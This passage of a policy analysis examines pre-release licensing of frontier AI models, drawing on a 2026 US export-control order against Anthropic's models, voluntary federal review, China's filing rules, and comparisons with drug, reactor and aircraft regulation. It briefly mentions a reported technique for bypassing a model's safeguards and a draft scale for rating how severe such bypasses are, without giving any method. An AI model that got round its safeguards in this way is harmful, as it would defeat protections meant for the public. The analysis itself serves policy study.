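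Anthropic may also not have been exporting anything. A user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. It could now argue that access to a model is an export because foreigners can use the model's answers to distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Experts can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that users run, yet sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the rules.

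Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's position is at least plausible. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as ordinary caution, where officials stop a possible export first and settle the technical merits later.

No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a software company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once the controls had ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion would have found it hard to win, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the review that courts give to other agencies' actions.

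### Voluntary review and the GPT-5.6 delay

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing or permit requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some companies wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

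The order uses a classified test of hacking ability instead of a compute threshold. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to devise the test and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model" (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026)). The test measures one danger more directly than compute does, but because it is classified, developers cannot use it to predict before training whether the process will cover their models.

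The administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt cheaper open models. Supporters of licensing most want these models checked before release. A watchdog group has sued for documents about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

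OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 shows how voluntary review can work. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited the launch to about 20 organisations that officials had approved (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA. OpenAI agreed to the limit two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best models, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

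### Lessons for a licence set by statute

A licensing statute could set public criteria and deadlines, require officials to give reasons and let developers appeal. The June order offered none of these protections, except whatever limited review a court might have allowed. The order is therefore strong evidence against giving officials unchecked discretion but weak evidence against licensing. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process fair, transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Opponents can reply that officials would keep some discretion under any statute, because they would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

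The episode shows a limit of testing before release. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A licensing authority that relied on those tests would probably have approved the model, and Amazon's report would have arrived within days. The authority would then have needed a rule for deciding whether the finding was serious enough to justify revoking the licence.

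That rule could not require perfect safeguards. Anthropic argues that people can partly bypass every developer's safeguards, so a ban on any model with a known bypass would stop all new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale for rating the severity of bypasses. The scale is based on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator could adopt such a scale, but it should be wary of judging developers by a standard they wrote themselves.

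Deadlines would prevent an indefinite wait. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require the NSA to review covered models before release and to finish within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore tend to let models through, as it would under a system of emergency orders.

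### China's filing requirement

Since August 2023, China has required companies to file with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the filing works like a licence, because a company can't open the service until the regulator accepts the filing. The rule has no compute threshold. It exempts research and internal use that doesn't serve the public in China, so it would not prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack.

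The tests are mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard from a national committee lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 answers, of which 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit is sensible because it stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

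Approval usually takes several months. One applicant told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed for reasons the regulator did not make clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has continued to grow.

A government can therefore approve hundreds of services before release without limiting the market to a few giant companies. But the published totals leave out companies that failed or never applied, so they don't show how much competition the rule prevented. China's example also supports the fear of political misuse. The rule openly enforces political limits on speech, and in June 2025 the Financial Times reported that, because of the trade dispute with the United States, the regulator had stalled the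 AI features that Apple and Alibaba planned for Chinese iPhones.

| Gate | What it covers | Published test | Time taken or allowed | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Two models from one company | None | 18 days | The models stay blocked |
| Voluntary US review | Models that reach a set level on a classified hacking test | None by September 2026 | Up to 30 days | The developer can release |
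| American AI Security Act | Models that new regulations would define | Regulations not yet written | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The developer can release |
| China's filing requirement | Public services that can influence opinion | Mostly about content | Usually several months | The service cannot open |

### Medicines, reactors and aircraft

Drug regulators have the advantage of an agreed test. A company gives some patients the new drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analyses the results itself. If the drug works, delaying its approval leads to deaths. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs approved in that period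 had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

However, in another study from 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. A law that gave AI examiners 30 days might create similar pressure to decide quickly.

The right standard of proof also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a 2015 working paper, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting good ones. The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. They calculated that about 28% would be better for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, but only about 1% for prostate cancer. An AI regulator could likewise require less proof to let hospitals use a model to find flaws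 in their own software than to let a developer publish the model's parameters. But the drug researchers had data on how many people each disease kills, and nobody has comparable figures for AI disasters.

Nuclear regulators can judge a reactor because the physics is well understood and engineers can calculate what happens when a pump or a pipe fails. Even so, NuScale, an American company, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application to certify a small reactor design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the certification took effect in early 2023. Blocking reactors can also cause harm. Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that when Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident, electricity prices rose, people heated their homes less and more of them died in cold weather.

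A new type of airliner takes roughly five to nine years to certify in the United States. The tests are detailed, but the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking because it lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and the regulator did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Aviation is still very safe, so relying on manufacturers can work, but it worked badly when Boeing had a reason to play down a change.

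AI examiners would be in a worse position than any of these regulators because they lack agreed tests and have less time. Developers replace models within months, so a review as long as an airliner's would end after the model had been replaced.

### Compliance costs and competition

Paperwork and testing are probably a small part of what a frontier model costs. If Anthropic's thousands of hours of safeguard testing took 5,000 hours at $300 an hour, testing would cost $1.5 million. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, so testing would add about 2%. For a model trained with a tenth of that compute, the same tests would add about 21%. This calculation leaves out a larger expense, which is that Anthropic also doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

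When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to check. Together that is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate was for high-risk uses such as recruitment, not for frontier models.

Delay could cost a developer much more than testing. If a new model would earn an extra $100 million a month, a 30-day review would cost its developer more than 60 times the assumed cost of testing. A large company can rely on income from its existing products while it waits, but a start-up with one model may run out of money.

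Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is a useful precedent because it imposed similar duties on large and small firms. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. The supplier market became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share.

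Supporters of licensing can reply that a high compute threshold exempts the small firms that the GDPR burdened. If a regulator lowered the threshold to cover efficient models, smaller firms would need simpler procedures or help paying for tests.

The June order removed Anthropic's newest models from the market while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale, so it did not protect the established companies as a group either. This kind of control favours whichever large company is not under suspicion, and it gives rivals a reason to report one another's flaws. Such reports might improve safety if officials can tell serious flaws from trivial ones.

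### Expertise, capture and political control

The American government has few people who could evaluate a frontier model. Its testing centre in the Commerce Department receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, América TeVé's Spanish version of an Associated Press report. A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about seven times the American centre's annual budget. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

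Developers could supply the staff and computing power an agency lacks, but that would increase the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Anthropic has promised government researchers both for testing, which would help an underfunded agency but make it dependent on a company it has to judge. The prospect of a job at a company can also influence the officials who regulate it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Congress could charge developers fees to pay for the government's own computers and experts, as it does for drug reviews, and limit when examiners may join companies they have tested. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

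A president might also use control over releases against companies that displease him. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic had refused to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills. This doesn't prove a political motive, and Amazon's report gave officials an independent reason to act. But because the government had published no criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a response to that report or to the dispute.

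Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not cooperate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that any administration could use such powers against a model it considers biased or "too woke". A statute with narrow criteria, written reasons and quick appeals would make such misuse harder. So would an independent agency, but officials at the testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

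### Delays for defenders

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws. The June order cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence, and most waited at least two weeks to get it back. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, although Anthropic might have needed some of those researchers to fix the problem that worried the government. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the letter of 26 June, which exempted those employees.

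A government that controls release can also help defenders by giving them access first. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June included operators of critical infrastructure, who could look for flaws in their own systems before the public had a similar tool. But a small hospital or a foreign water company is unlikely to get early access. The advantage also lasts only until attackers obtain a comparable model, so a long review could leave the excluded defenders worse off than immediate release would.

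### Limits from free-speech law

The US First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to require permission before someone speaks. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could license films only if the censor decided quickly and justified any ban in court, and the court ruled promptly. If those safeguards applied to AI models, a licensing system with no court review or deadline for decisions would be unconstitutional.

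It is unsettled whether First Amendment protections apply to the release of AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring export licences for encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but it withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and never issued a new one. Another appeals court held in 2001 that computer code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case.

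A licence that tests whether a model can break into computers therefore has a better chance in court than one that tests the opinions in its output. The Chinese standard, with its rules on political content, would almost certainly fail. Open-weight models are the hardest case for American lawmakers. Publishing a model's parameters is more like publishing source code than selling access is, so the speech objection is strongest for open-weight releases, which a government cannot undo.
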